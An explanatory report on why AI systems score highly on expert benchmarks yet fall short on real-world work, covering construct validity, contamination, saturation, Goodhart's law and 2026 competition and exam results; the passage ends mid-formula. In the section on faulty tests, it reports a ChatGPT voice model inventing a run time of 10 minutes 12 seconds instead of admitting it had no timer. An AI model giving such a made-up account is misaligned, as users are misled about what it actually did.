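# Reading the gap between AI results on expert benchmarks and performance on real-world tasks

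## What a benchmark score is and what is inferred from it

In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. In March 2026 the best AI model at reading analog clocks got about half of them right. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes both results. Different models earned them, so together they describe a generation of systems rather than any single model. The contrast still raises the question of how much to conclude from either score.

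Both numbers are benchmark scores, or close to it. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The practice took hold in the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA adopted the routine of training a system on one part of a dataset and scoring it on a part it has never seen. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes this routine as the field's convention ever since. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

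Early benchmarks covered narrow skills such as transcribing speech or labelling photographs. Today's language models are also tested on *expert benchmarks*, which are exam questions or competition problems that are hard for trained people. One of the most used is MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the exam that doctors must pass to practise in the United States. Each question briefly describes a patient and gives four possible answers.

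Scores like these usually come with a *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. The choice of baseline strongly affects how a score is interpreted. On MedQA, the usual baselines are the 60% pass mark and the 87% scored by human experts, so a model at 75% is comfortably above one and well below the other. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) warns that test scores are most misleading when people use them to compare humans with machines.

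Other benchmarks test an *agent*, an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or a terminal. An agent's score depends partly on its *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and error handling. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of repairs to real software projects. Stanford HAI charts only the results from runs under one shared harness, so that the remaining differences reflect the models.

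Saturation and contamination make a benchmark less useful. *Saturation* is the point at which scores are so high that the benchmark no longer separates systems. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, note that no particular score marks this point, because it depends on whether the leading systems' scores are still spread out. They cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that rated 29 as highly saturated or worse. *Contamination* means that test questions or answers appeared in a model's training data. It defeats the DARPA routine, which relies on testing systems on material they have not seen.

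### Four steps from a score to a general claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a score alone measures, at best, performance on one dataset and one concrete problem, and that any larger scientific conclusion needs extra assumptions. In public discussion the assumptions usually go by too fast to notice. Spelled out, the inference has four steps:

1. This system got this score.
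2. It has the ability that the test names.
3. That ability carries over to practical tasks.
4. The system is generally capable.

People infer from a score of 94.7% on MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, that a model knows medicine, then that it would treat patients well, and finally that it is as capable as a doctor, and so presumably capable at most things.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models on four medical benchmarks in September 2026. Two of them, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, tied at 94.7% on MedQA, with a 95% confidence interval from 93.3% to 95.8%. The interval accounts for chance in which questions came up, but not for a different prompt or a reworded question. It therefore doesn't measure *reliability*, which is how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats the same task or changes it slightly. Kearns points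 to several studies in which harmless edits, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores sharply. Faulty answer keys can also distort a score, though probably not by much on MedQA, where only 12 of the 1,273 questions were missed by all twelve models in the main comparison.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A model could score the same 94.7% by knowing medicine, by remembering the questions, or by spotting which of four options looks right.

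To test whether models had memorized the benchmark, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four answer options and had it guess the question. The strongest models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions, far more than blind guessing would produce, although distinctive options can give a question away. But the models also did well on questions they could not reconstruct, averaging 81.0%, compared with 88.4% on the ones they could. Easy questions are presumably easier both to answer and to reconstruct, so even that 7.4-point gap may overstate how much memory helped. Contamination seems to raise the score slightly but not to account for most of it.

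The answer options matter much more. When the same researchers removed them and had the models write their own answers, average accuracy across three of the benchmarks fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and each of the twelve models lost at least about 24 points. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept the options but replaced the correct one with "None of the other answers". On 68 questions that a clinician had checked, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%.

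The drop shows that the 94.7% score measures medical knowledge plus the ability to use the four answer options, which patients don't provide. It doesn't prove that the models never knew any medicine. Some exam questions make little sense without their options (one, about a lower molar, ends "the true statement is"), and others have several defensible answers, of which the key accepts only one. Neither team tested doctors on the altered questions, and doctors would surely lose some points too.

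*Predictive validity* is how well a test score predicts performance on something outside the test. Examination scores have some predictive validity for human doctors. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance*, a British study of examination results and later disciplinary action, reviews a 2014 finding by Norcini and colleagues that among foreign-trained doctors in the United States, lower examination scores went with higher patient mortality a decade later. But in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, differences between physicians accounted for just 5% of the variability in patients' likelihood of dying, and differences between hospitals for 12%, so even a perfect test of doctors could explain little of who survives. Findings are also mixed on whether scores predict performance in residency, the supervised hospital training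 that follows medical school, according to *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum*.

Any predictive power the examination has for people does not automatically carry over to a language model. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) compare the examination to the SAT, which is used as a proxy for later success at college. The examination was refined as a proxy through decades of observing human candidates, and they see no compelling reason to think that it works the same way for a language model.

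They also tested the matter. For each MedQA question they took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, and pulled ten real progress notes from a hospital's records in which a physician had written that same drug or diagnosis into the plan. Then they measured

$$\alpha = P(\text{correct on the real case} \mid \text{correct on the matching exam question}).$$

If the examination predicted practice perfectly, $\alpha$ would be close to 1. GPT-4's $\alpha$ was 0.29 and its overall accuracy on the real cases was 0.28, so a correct examination answer barely predicted whether it would get the matching patient right. The connection was stronger for other models, with $\alpha$ up to 14 points above their overall accuracy, but no model's $\alpha$ exceeded 0.56.

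There are reasons to discount these numbers. The models are old, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which may reflect caution more than ignorance. Matching cases by their final diagnosis is also crude, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge, because the same disease can be much harder to spot in one patient than in another. The experiment is now most useful as an example of how to test this step, by collecting practical cases and checking how models do on them.

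The last step, from a benchmark score to general capability, is the one people take most casually, because the inference usually holds for humans. A medical licensing examination can be narrow because a doctor who passes it can safely be assumed to have many other abilities, such as reading a clock, from childhood, schooling and years on the wards. A model's score doesn't justify the same assumption, because the model lacks that background.

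The inference fails even within medicine. The models that beat the expert baseline on MedQA by almost eight points fell about six points short of experts on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance examinations (83.8% against 90%). Construct validity can fail here too, this time because the construct is so broad that any single examination samples only a small part of it.

### How often benchmark makers argue for validity

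If most benchmarks came with evidence of construct validity, readers could mostly trust the inference from score to ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked whether benchmarks have such evidence. They started with 46,114 articles published up to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

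Of the 445 articles, 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about a third of the articles compared models with a human baseline.

The 53.4% is, if anything, too high, because the reviewers counted authors who only suggested that their design captured users' needs better. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the best known.

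For nearly half of the benchmarks in the review, readers who want to infer an ability from a score have to supply the argument for that inference themselves. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, conclude from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". The count doesn't support that conclusion, because an article that gives no argument for validity may still describe a valid test.

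In the review, 81.3% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a key. That method suits a *verifiable task*, one whose result a machine can check quickly, such as a proof, a program with tests or a multiple-choice answer. A treatment plan or a difficult conversation with a family is much harder to score, so benchmark makers have a reason to leave such tasks out. Benchmark makers also choose some questions for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse problems from AIME, an American school competition that bans calculators. Those problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score on them would not predict accuracy with more awkward numbers.

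### Better than a rival, right at a given rate, fit to replace a person

Much of the confusion about benchmarks comes from treating three different claims as one. When system A scores 94.7%, different readers may conclude that it is better than system B, that it is right about 95% of the time, or that it can do the work of a doctor. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a flaw that invalidates one may not affect another.

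Claiming that one system is better than another requires the same tasks, the same harness and a gap larger than chance would produce. Wrong answer keys have little effect on this comparison because they tend to lower every system's score together. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model audit the hardest questions, dropped 125 doubtful ones, and found the order of their twelve models unchanged. Saturation, however, prevents comparison among the top models. The four leading models had overlapping confidence intervals on every benchmark, so the benchmarks could sort models into tiers but not rank the ones at the top.

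Rankings also carry over to new data better than scores do, at least in some fields. Hardt reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that image-recognition models kept their order from one photograph collection to another, even when researchers had built the new collection to be as unlike the original as possible. Their accuracy figures did not carry over. How far this holds for language models in practical work is less clear. In the hospital experiment, GPT-4 scored higher than Llama 3 on the examination questions (71% to 54%) but lower on the real patients (28% to 48%).

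Saturation does not undermine the claim that A succeeds at a given rate. A test on which every system scores 95% is useless for choosing between them, but it still shows that they all score 95%. For the rate to apply to a user's tasks, the test must contain a sample of tasks that resembles them. The rate is also fragile, since the same questions without their options gave a very different one. A 95% success rate can mean that the model always fails the same one question in twenty, or that it has a one-in-twenty chance of failing any given question. In the first case, people can learn which questions not to give it, while in the second they have to check every answer.

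The claim that a system can replace a person at a job needs much more evidence. It requires a success rate for each of the job's tasks, including the ones nobody thinks to write down, and an account of how much harm the errors do and who catches them. The human baseline of 87% provides none of this, because it measures how well experts did on an examination, not how well they look after patients. The licensing examination itself is meant to check only that a person has the knowledge to begin practising, and other people assess things like work ethic, time management and dealing with people. MedQA is narrower still. Alaa and colleagues found that it favours diagnosis over treatment, and that its patient descriptions are much tidier than real notes, which mix the relevant facts with many irrelevant ones. Evidence for replacement would have to come from the work itself, with a system doing most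 of the job and somebody recording what went wrong.

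## Proposed explanations for passing the exam and failing the job

Researchers and commentators have proposed six main explanations for why AI systems pass expert exams but fail at practical work. Four concern the models' abilities and two concern what the tests measure. Several could be true at once, but they make different predictions, so later evidence can support one and count against another.

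### Training improves what a program can check

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review of 2025 that Willison (2025) quotes, names reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the major new stage in training language models. It comes after a model has learned to predict text, and it works as a loop:

1. The developer picks a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that has to pass tests.
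2. The model writes many attempts, each with its working.
3. The program marks each attempt right or wrong.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that successful attempts become more likely.
5. The loop moves on to other problems, and can run millions of times.

In the simplest version, step 4 follows the gradient

$$\nabla_w J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

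where $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $w$ writes attempt $y$ at problem $x$. The reward $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the model's average success rate on that problem. Attempts that beat the average become more probable. If every attempt fails, $r$ equals $b$ each time and the model learns nothing, so the method needs a reliable checker and problems that the model sometimes solves.

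Few jobs offer those conditions. Karpathy, in an earlier post that Willison (2025) also quotes, says that the model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward for each. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, stated the general rule that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Mathematical proofs are verifiable in this sense, but legal arguments aren't, because no program can grade a million of them quickly and accurately. Verifiable tasks are also easy to turn into benchmarks, so benchmarks would show this kind of progress at its fastest.

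Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit how fast society feels the effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They therefore have two reasons to expect that high scores won't quickly lead to finished work, and only the first, the chasm, concerns AI's ability.

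*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes two case studies that Kapoor, Narayanan and their collaborators present as part of their evidence for the gap. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing and model credits to answer them. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. The team acknowledges that two papers are a small sample, and that the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

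The obvious objection is that developers can also train models on work that can't be checked automatically, by having a second model grade a plan or an essay against written criteria and using the grades as rewards. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* surveys such techniques and the companies working on them, though Wing is a venture-capital firm and has reason to be optimistic. One reply is that the second model's judgment then limits how much the new model can learn. Hardt, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that models acting as judges favour their own output. When the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

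Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* gives a much stronger version of the explanation. It argues that problems with clear answers and vague problems, such as how to live well, require unrelated abilities, and that only the first kind of ability can be trained. That seems too strong, since people get better at writing and negotiating from feedback that is slow, vague and sometimes wrong. Kapoor and colleagues don't go that far, and plan to repeat their evaluations with better models and harnesses.

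If the explanation is right, each new generation of models should improve faster on checkable tasks than on tasks of similar length in the same field that a person has to judge. A gap at a single date would prove little, because the human-judged tasks might be harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared the two kinds of task, and this report covers its results later, with the records of delegated work.

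### Human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their reasoning programs to cameras and robot arms. The programs could reason roughly as well as college freshmen, but the best robot controllers took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, recalls this as a shock. Carnegie Mellon, where he worked, later built desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot built at the time to move the pieces would have been unreliable.

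In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec described what is now known as Moravec's paradox. It is fairly easy to get a computer to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do both extremely well and people barely notice the effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

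Moravec also estimated that matching the human retina would take a billion computations a second, the power of a leading supercomputer at the time, and that matching the whole brain would take ten trillion. He judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and common sense.

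Moravec's paradox would explain why a model can pass a medical licensing exam but misread a clock. The exam is hard for people mostly because it takes years to learn the material, which a model absorbs from text in training. But people have come to state the paradox more loosely over time. The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* distinguishes Moravec's claim, which was about the computation that perception needs, from the popular rule that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa.

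In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested this popular rule, and that it seems plausible because of which tasks researchers find interesting. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, so neither attracts much discussion. Without such tasks, the only ones left are easy for one and hard for the other. He also points out that image recognition was used to illustrate the paradox until about 2012, when deep learning improved it dramatically.

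Narayanan's argument counts against the popular rule, but interpreting an exam score requires only the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to its difficulty for machines. His four groups of tasks are consistent with that claim. The image-recognition example even fits Moravec's original version fairly well, since by Narayanan's account most of the scientific ideas existed in the 1980s, but the breakthrough had to wait for the computation that graphics chips supplied.

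Narayanan says the question could be settled by sampling tasks without regard to whether AI researchers care about them, then plotting how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for AI. If the weaker claim is right, the two should have little relationship. If models instead failed most often at the tasks people find hardest, passing a hard exam would be good evidence that a model can do easier things.

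### Examination questions supply their context

In February 2026 a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, the company Opper asked 53 models the question once each, and 42 said to walk. Yubo Li and colleagues then studied the pattern in six open-source models and found that the short distance influenced the answer between 8.7 and 38 times as strongly as the goal of washing the car.

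Real work is full of unstated requirements, which exam writers avoid because each question needs one defensible answer. In Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), developer advocate Waldek Mastykarz lists what SWE-bench leaves out: a company's private software that the model has never seen, the team's conventions, and the team's instructions for its agents. He argues from experience, without giving measurements, that a model that scores well on repairs to popular public projects could be mediocre on an internal system that looks similar but works differently.

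*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes an older example from medicine. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, did well in internal validation and far worse in hospitals. The case shows how much performance can change between testing and hospital use, but it provides little evidence of how a language model would perform, because the sepsis tool was a predictive one.

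Work can also supply more context than a test does, which counts against the explanation. Mastykarz notes that most benchmark harnesses give a model only the code and a description of the fault. An agent with a company's documentation and message history might do better on the job than in the benchmark. IBM has argued that the car wash episode is as much about ambiguous intent as about reasoning.

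The best reply is that an agent can have access to information without knowing which piece of it matters. A worker who has been in an office for five years knows that the customer database is out of date, while an agent with access to the same database may trust it. Mastykarz adds that some models struggle with long contexts or a large choice of tools. So more context could help or hurt, and it would take an experiment to find out which.

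Researchers could test whether missing context causes these failures by taking practical tasks that a model fails and adding the missing facts to the instructions, changing nothing else. The success rate should rise sharply if missing context is the main cause. Any failures that remain when the model has every relevant fact must have another cause.

### Errors compound over long tasks

A job can take hundreds of steps, and even a small chance of error at each step makes failure at some point likely. Exam questions take few steps, so they end before errors can accumulate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has made a version of this argument about language models, which write their answers a word or part of a word at a time. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that benchmarks favour short tasks, so most would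 miss the effect.

The two attempts at AI research show how early mistakes can affect a whole project. Both agents gave up their most ambitious research targets within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach in the remaining five days.

However, errors compound only if nobody corrects them. Programmers often make mistakes and fix them when a test fails, and agents can do the same. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes METR's chart as showing that the length of task AI can complete has grown exponentially for years, although he doubts that the chart reflects real work. Such growth would be hard to explain if small errors were an insurmountable barrier.

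But to correct a mistake, an agent has to notice it and then fix it. In the research experiment, the agents used AI tools to review their own drafts, and those reviews identified many of the problems that the human experts raised later. The agents added caveats to their findings and continued in the same direction. If this is typical, errors compound most where no automatic test forces agents to address them, which makes the effect of compounding errors hard to separate from the effect of training on checkable answers.

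To isolate the effect of compounding errors, researchers could chain together more and more steps that a model performs reliably one at a time. If errors compound, success should fall as the chain grows, and having a person correct the work at intervals should recover most of the loss. If the model instead lacks one particular skill, it should do well on long tasks that don't need that skill.

### Tests stop measuring once they become targets

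Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Benchmark scores are targets. Hardt's essay describes the heads of technology companies quoting their results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge, to shareholders.

A developer can inflate a score without ever seeing the questions. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, distinguish contamination from "training on the test task", which means preparing a model on material that shares the benchmark's format and grading. It resembles drilling a pupil on past papers. They don't regard it as cheating, and they model it as a game. Developer $i$ has a model of underlying ability $\theta_i$ and puts effort $e_i$ into benchmark-specific training. The score $v_i$ depends on both,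 and the developer's payoff is

$$U_i = R_{\mathrm{rank}(v_i)} - c(e_i)$$

where $R$ is the reward for a place on the leaderboard and $c$ is the cost of the effort. A developer whose model is slightly behind a rival's can gain by spending just enough to overtake it, and the rival may then gain by spending more. Chen and colleagues prove that under current rules the game generally has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no developer would gain by changing alone. Developers have no stable level of effort to settle on, and outsiders can't tell how much of a score is ability and how much is preparation.

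Hardt also makes the best argument against making too much of Goodhart's law. He agrees with critics that benchmarks invite gaming, but asks why they worked anyway. Rankings of image-recognition models stayed stable through nearly a decade of fierce competition on one benchmark, ImageNet, so competitive pressure doesn't ruin every test.

Hardt argues that language models changed the conditions of benchmarking. ImageNet came with a fixed training set that every competitor used. Language-model benchmarks usually provide only the test, and developers train on whatever they like, so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for that test. Hardt thinks this can be fixed. In tune-before-test, a remedy that Chen and colleagues study, the organisers give every model the same small amount of benchmark-specific training before scoring it. Further training for the benchmark then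 brings little benefit, and under mild conditions the competition among developers has a single equilibrium, which ranks models by ability.

Researchers tried this on one benchmark with Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. After 3,000 steps of shared training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 further steps to change the ranking. Neighbouring models differ in size by a factor of two or more, so their order is presumably harder to change than that of closely matched commercial rivals. Organisers would also need permission to train each company's model, and not every company would give it.

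Goodhart's law predicts that scores will drop when researchers replace a famous benchmark's questions with new ones of the same kind and difficulty, and that the drop will be largest on the benchmarks that companies advertise. Testing people on both versions would show whether the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

### The tests are faulty, or the models are catching up

A TikTok user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it seconds later, and was told the run had taken 10 minutes and 12 seconds. R&D World reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer and that a fix might take another year. The missing timer is a fault in the harness, but the model also erred by inventing a time instead of admitting the problem.

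Grading also introduces errors. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it found material flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems it examined, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*. A flawed test can reject a correct repair and make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI, which announced the audit in February 2026, also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human repair or details of the problem statement for some tasks, which makes models look better than they are.

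Comparisons with people can also be unfair. The experts who rejected the agents' research papers had spent months on the same questions, while the agents had six days. But the agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model credit unspent, so a shortage of time can't fully explain the result. The harness may be at fault, since it influences how an agent budgets its time and money.

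Finally, some failures may be out of date. Even *Infinite midwit* grants that models have learned to count the letter r in "strawberry" and no longer recommend glue on pizza. Kapoor and his collaborators have themselves found a success outside the benchmarks. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, a task that involves much besides writing code.

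In November 2026, Naam thought the gap was widening. He compared forecasts of AI progress with OpenAI's records of its own internal use of AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. He reasons that if later models were closing the gap, the recorded task lengths and the forecasts should be converging.

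But his comparison is with forecasts, and performance on real work did improve over those months. Four months is also too short to tell a long delay from a permanent limit. A better test would be to keep a private, unchanged set of practical tasks that current models fail. If the measurements are faulty, the same models should score higher once researchers improve the harness and the grading. If real-world performance is only lagging, later models should pass most of the remaining tasks.

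### Which gaps would last

The explanations differ in how long they imply the gap will last, which often depends on what people manage to build or write down.

| Explanation | What would close the gap | Lasting or temporary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on checkable answers | A dependable way to reward work that no program can check | Lasting until someone finds one |
| Human difficulty misleads | More computation and training for the skills people find easy | Temporary for each skill |
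| Missing context | Access to records, and better judgment about which ones matter | Temporary for written knowledge, lasting for what nobody records |
| Compounding errors | Fewer errors per step and better recovery | Temporary, though very long tasks stay difficult for longest |
| Tests as targets | New questions, or equal preparation for every model | Temporary for each benchmark, but it returns as long as scores sell models |
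| Faulty tests or lag | Better harnesses, fairer comparisons and newer models | Temporary |

Training on checkable answers and Goodhart's law both imply high scores on a famous mathematics benchmark, but results on a new competition with unseen problems could help distinguish the two explanations. A model should do about as well on the competition as on the benchmark if its training gave it real mathematical ability, and worse if it was trained mainly to score well on the benchmark.

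## Results on expert examinations and competition problems

Competitions use new problems, so they help show whether a model's ability goes beyond preparation for a famous benchmark. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems each July. Contestants write full proofs over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42. A model tested when the problems are released can't have seen the answers in training, though its developer may still have trained it on decades of past papers.

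At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days of computing. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold. Stanford HAI notes that it worked in ordinary language throughout and finished within the contestants' time limit. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's paper, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

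The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is the leading programming contest for university students. Teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of the judges' hidden tests. At the 2025 world finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. OpenAI reports that the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest took nine tries. A machine can run many attempts in parallel during the five hours, so the contest was less even than the shared time limit makes it look.

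### Examinations written by specialists

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, drawn from the larger set in *GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023). Specialists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions. Two other specialists then tried each question, as did three skilled people from other fields who could search the web. The Diamond set includes only questions that the specialists got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. On the full set, specialists scored 65%, outsiders 34% and the best GPT-4 system 39%.

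By September 2026, GPQA Diamond could no longer separate the leading models. In the results table of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a spread of about seven questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped GPQA Diamond from its index that month because it was saturated.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is broader and harder, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. In one question, the solver must say how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice and the rest need an exact answer. A second model compares each answer with the key, so a fraction and its decimal equivalent both count.

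The organisers tested each question on several leading models before any human reviewed it. A question advanced only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than guessing. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Two rounds of expert review then narrowed these down to the final exam.

This filter helps explain why the first scores were so low, which Phan and colleagues say was "partially by design". In early 2025 the best model on the full exam, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%. The models also gave wrong answers with great confidence. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools such as web search, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 74.2% with tools, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*.

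FrontierMath, from the AI-tracking research group Epoch AI, is the hardest of the mathematics examinations. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes 338 original problems, written and vetted by expert mathematicians, that typically take a specialist several hours. Epoch AI puts the 43 hardest in Tier 4 and keeps nearly all the problems private. A model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (the words and parts of words it reads and writes). It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

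Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about a third of the problems to all of them during 2026. The earliest two scores below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and the June scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's score. The last score, from a run by Epoch on 29 September, is listed on LLM Reference's results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

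| Model | Date | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Early 2026 | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | Corrected | About 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | Corrected | 100% |

The switch to a corrected version matters, because the original had many faulty problems.

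### Proofs of open problems

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The result concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix, and the proofs establish that this is not true of the permanent. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Test-taking skill can't account for the result, since there were no answer options to choose from and no known proof to remember.

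A famous proof doesn't show how often a model succeeds, because a company can try many open problems and announce only the ones it solves. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* makes this point about an earlier OpenAI result, the disproof of a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years before. OpenAI credited an unreleased model, but a mathematician then got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result. The disproof was real mathematics, but it was weak evidence that the unreleased model was better than the public one.

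A fixed list of problems provides the denominator needed to calculate a success rate. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems, all open as of August 2026, which a model must prove or disprove in Lean. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people and AI systems have since solved a total of 17 of the problems. As of 29 October, every model that Epoch had tested had a published training cutoff earlier than any of the solutions, so none could have learned a solution in training.

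### Faulty questions

Some questions on these tests have wrong answers in the key, and others have no single right answer. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, was once a serious test. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, an early model scored 55% on it and a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. By 2023 the test was easy for OpenAI's best model, and faults in the questions and answer key accounted for much of the difference between models' scores.

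Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for invalid questions in GSM8K and eight other benchmarks by studying the pattern of right and wrong answers. They recorded which models got which questions right, between 40 and 91 models per benchmark, and assumed that a single ability explains the results. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is then

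$$P(\text{correct}_{ij}) = \sigma(\theta_i - z_j)$$

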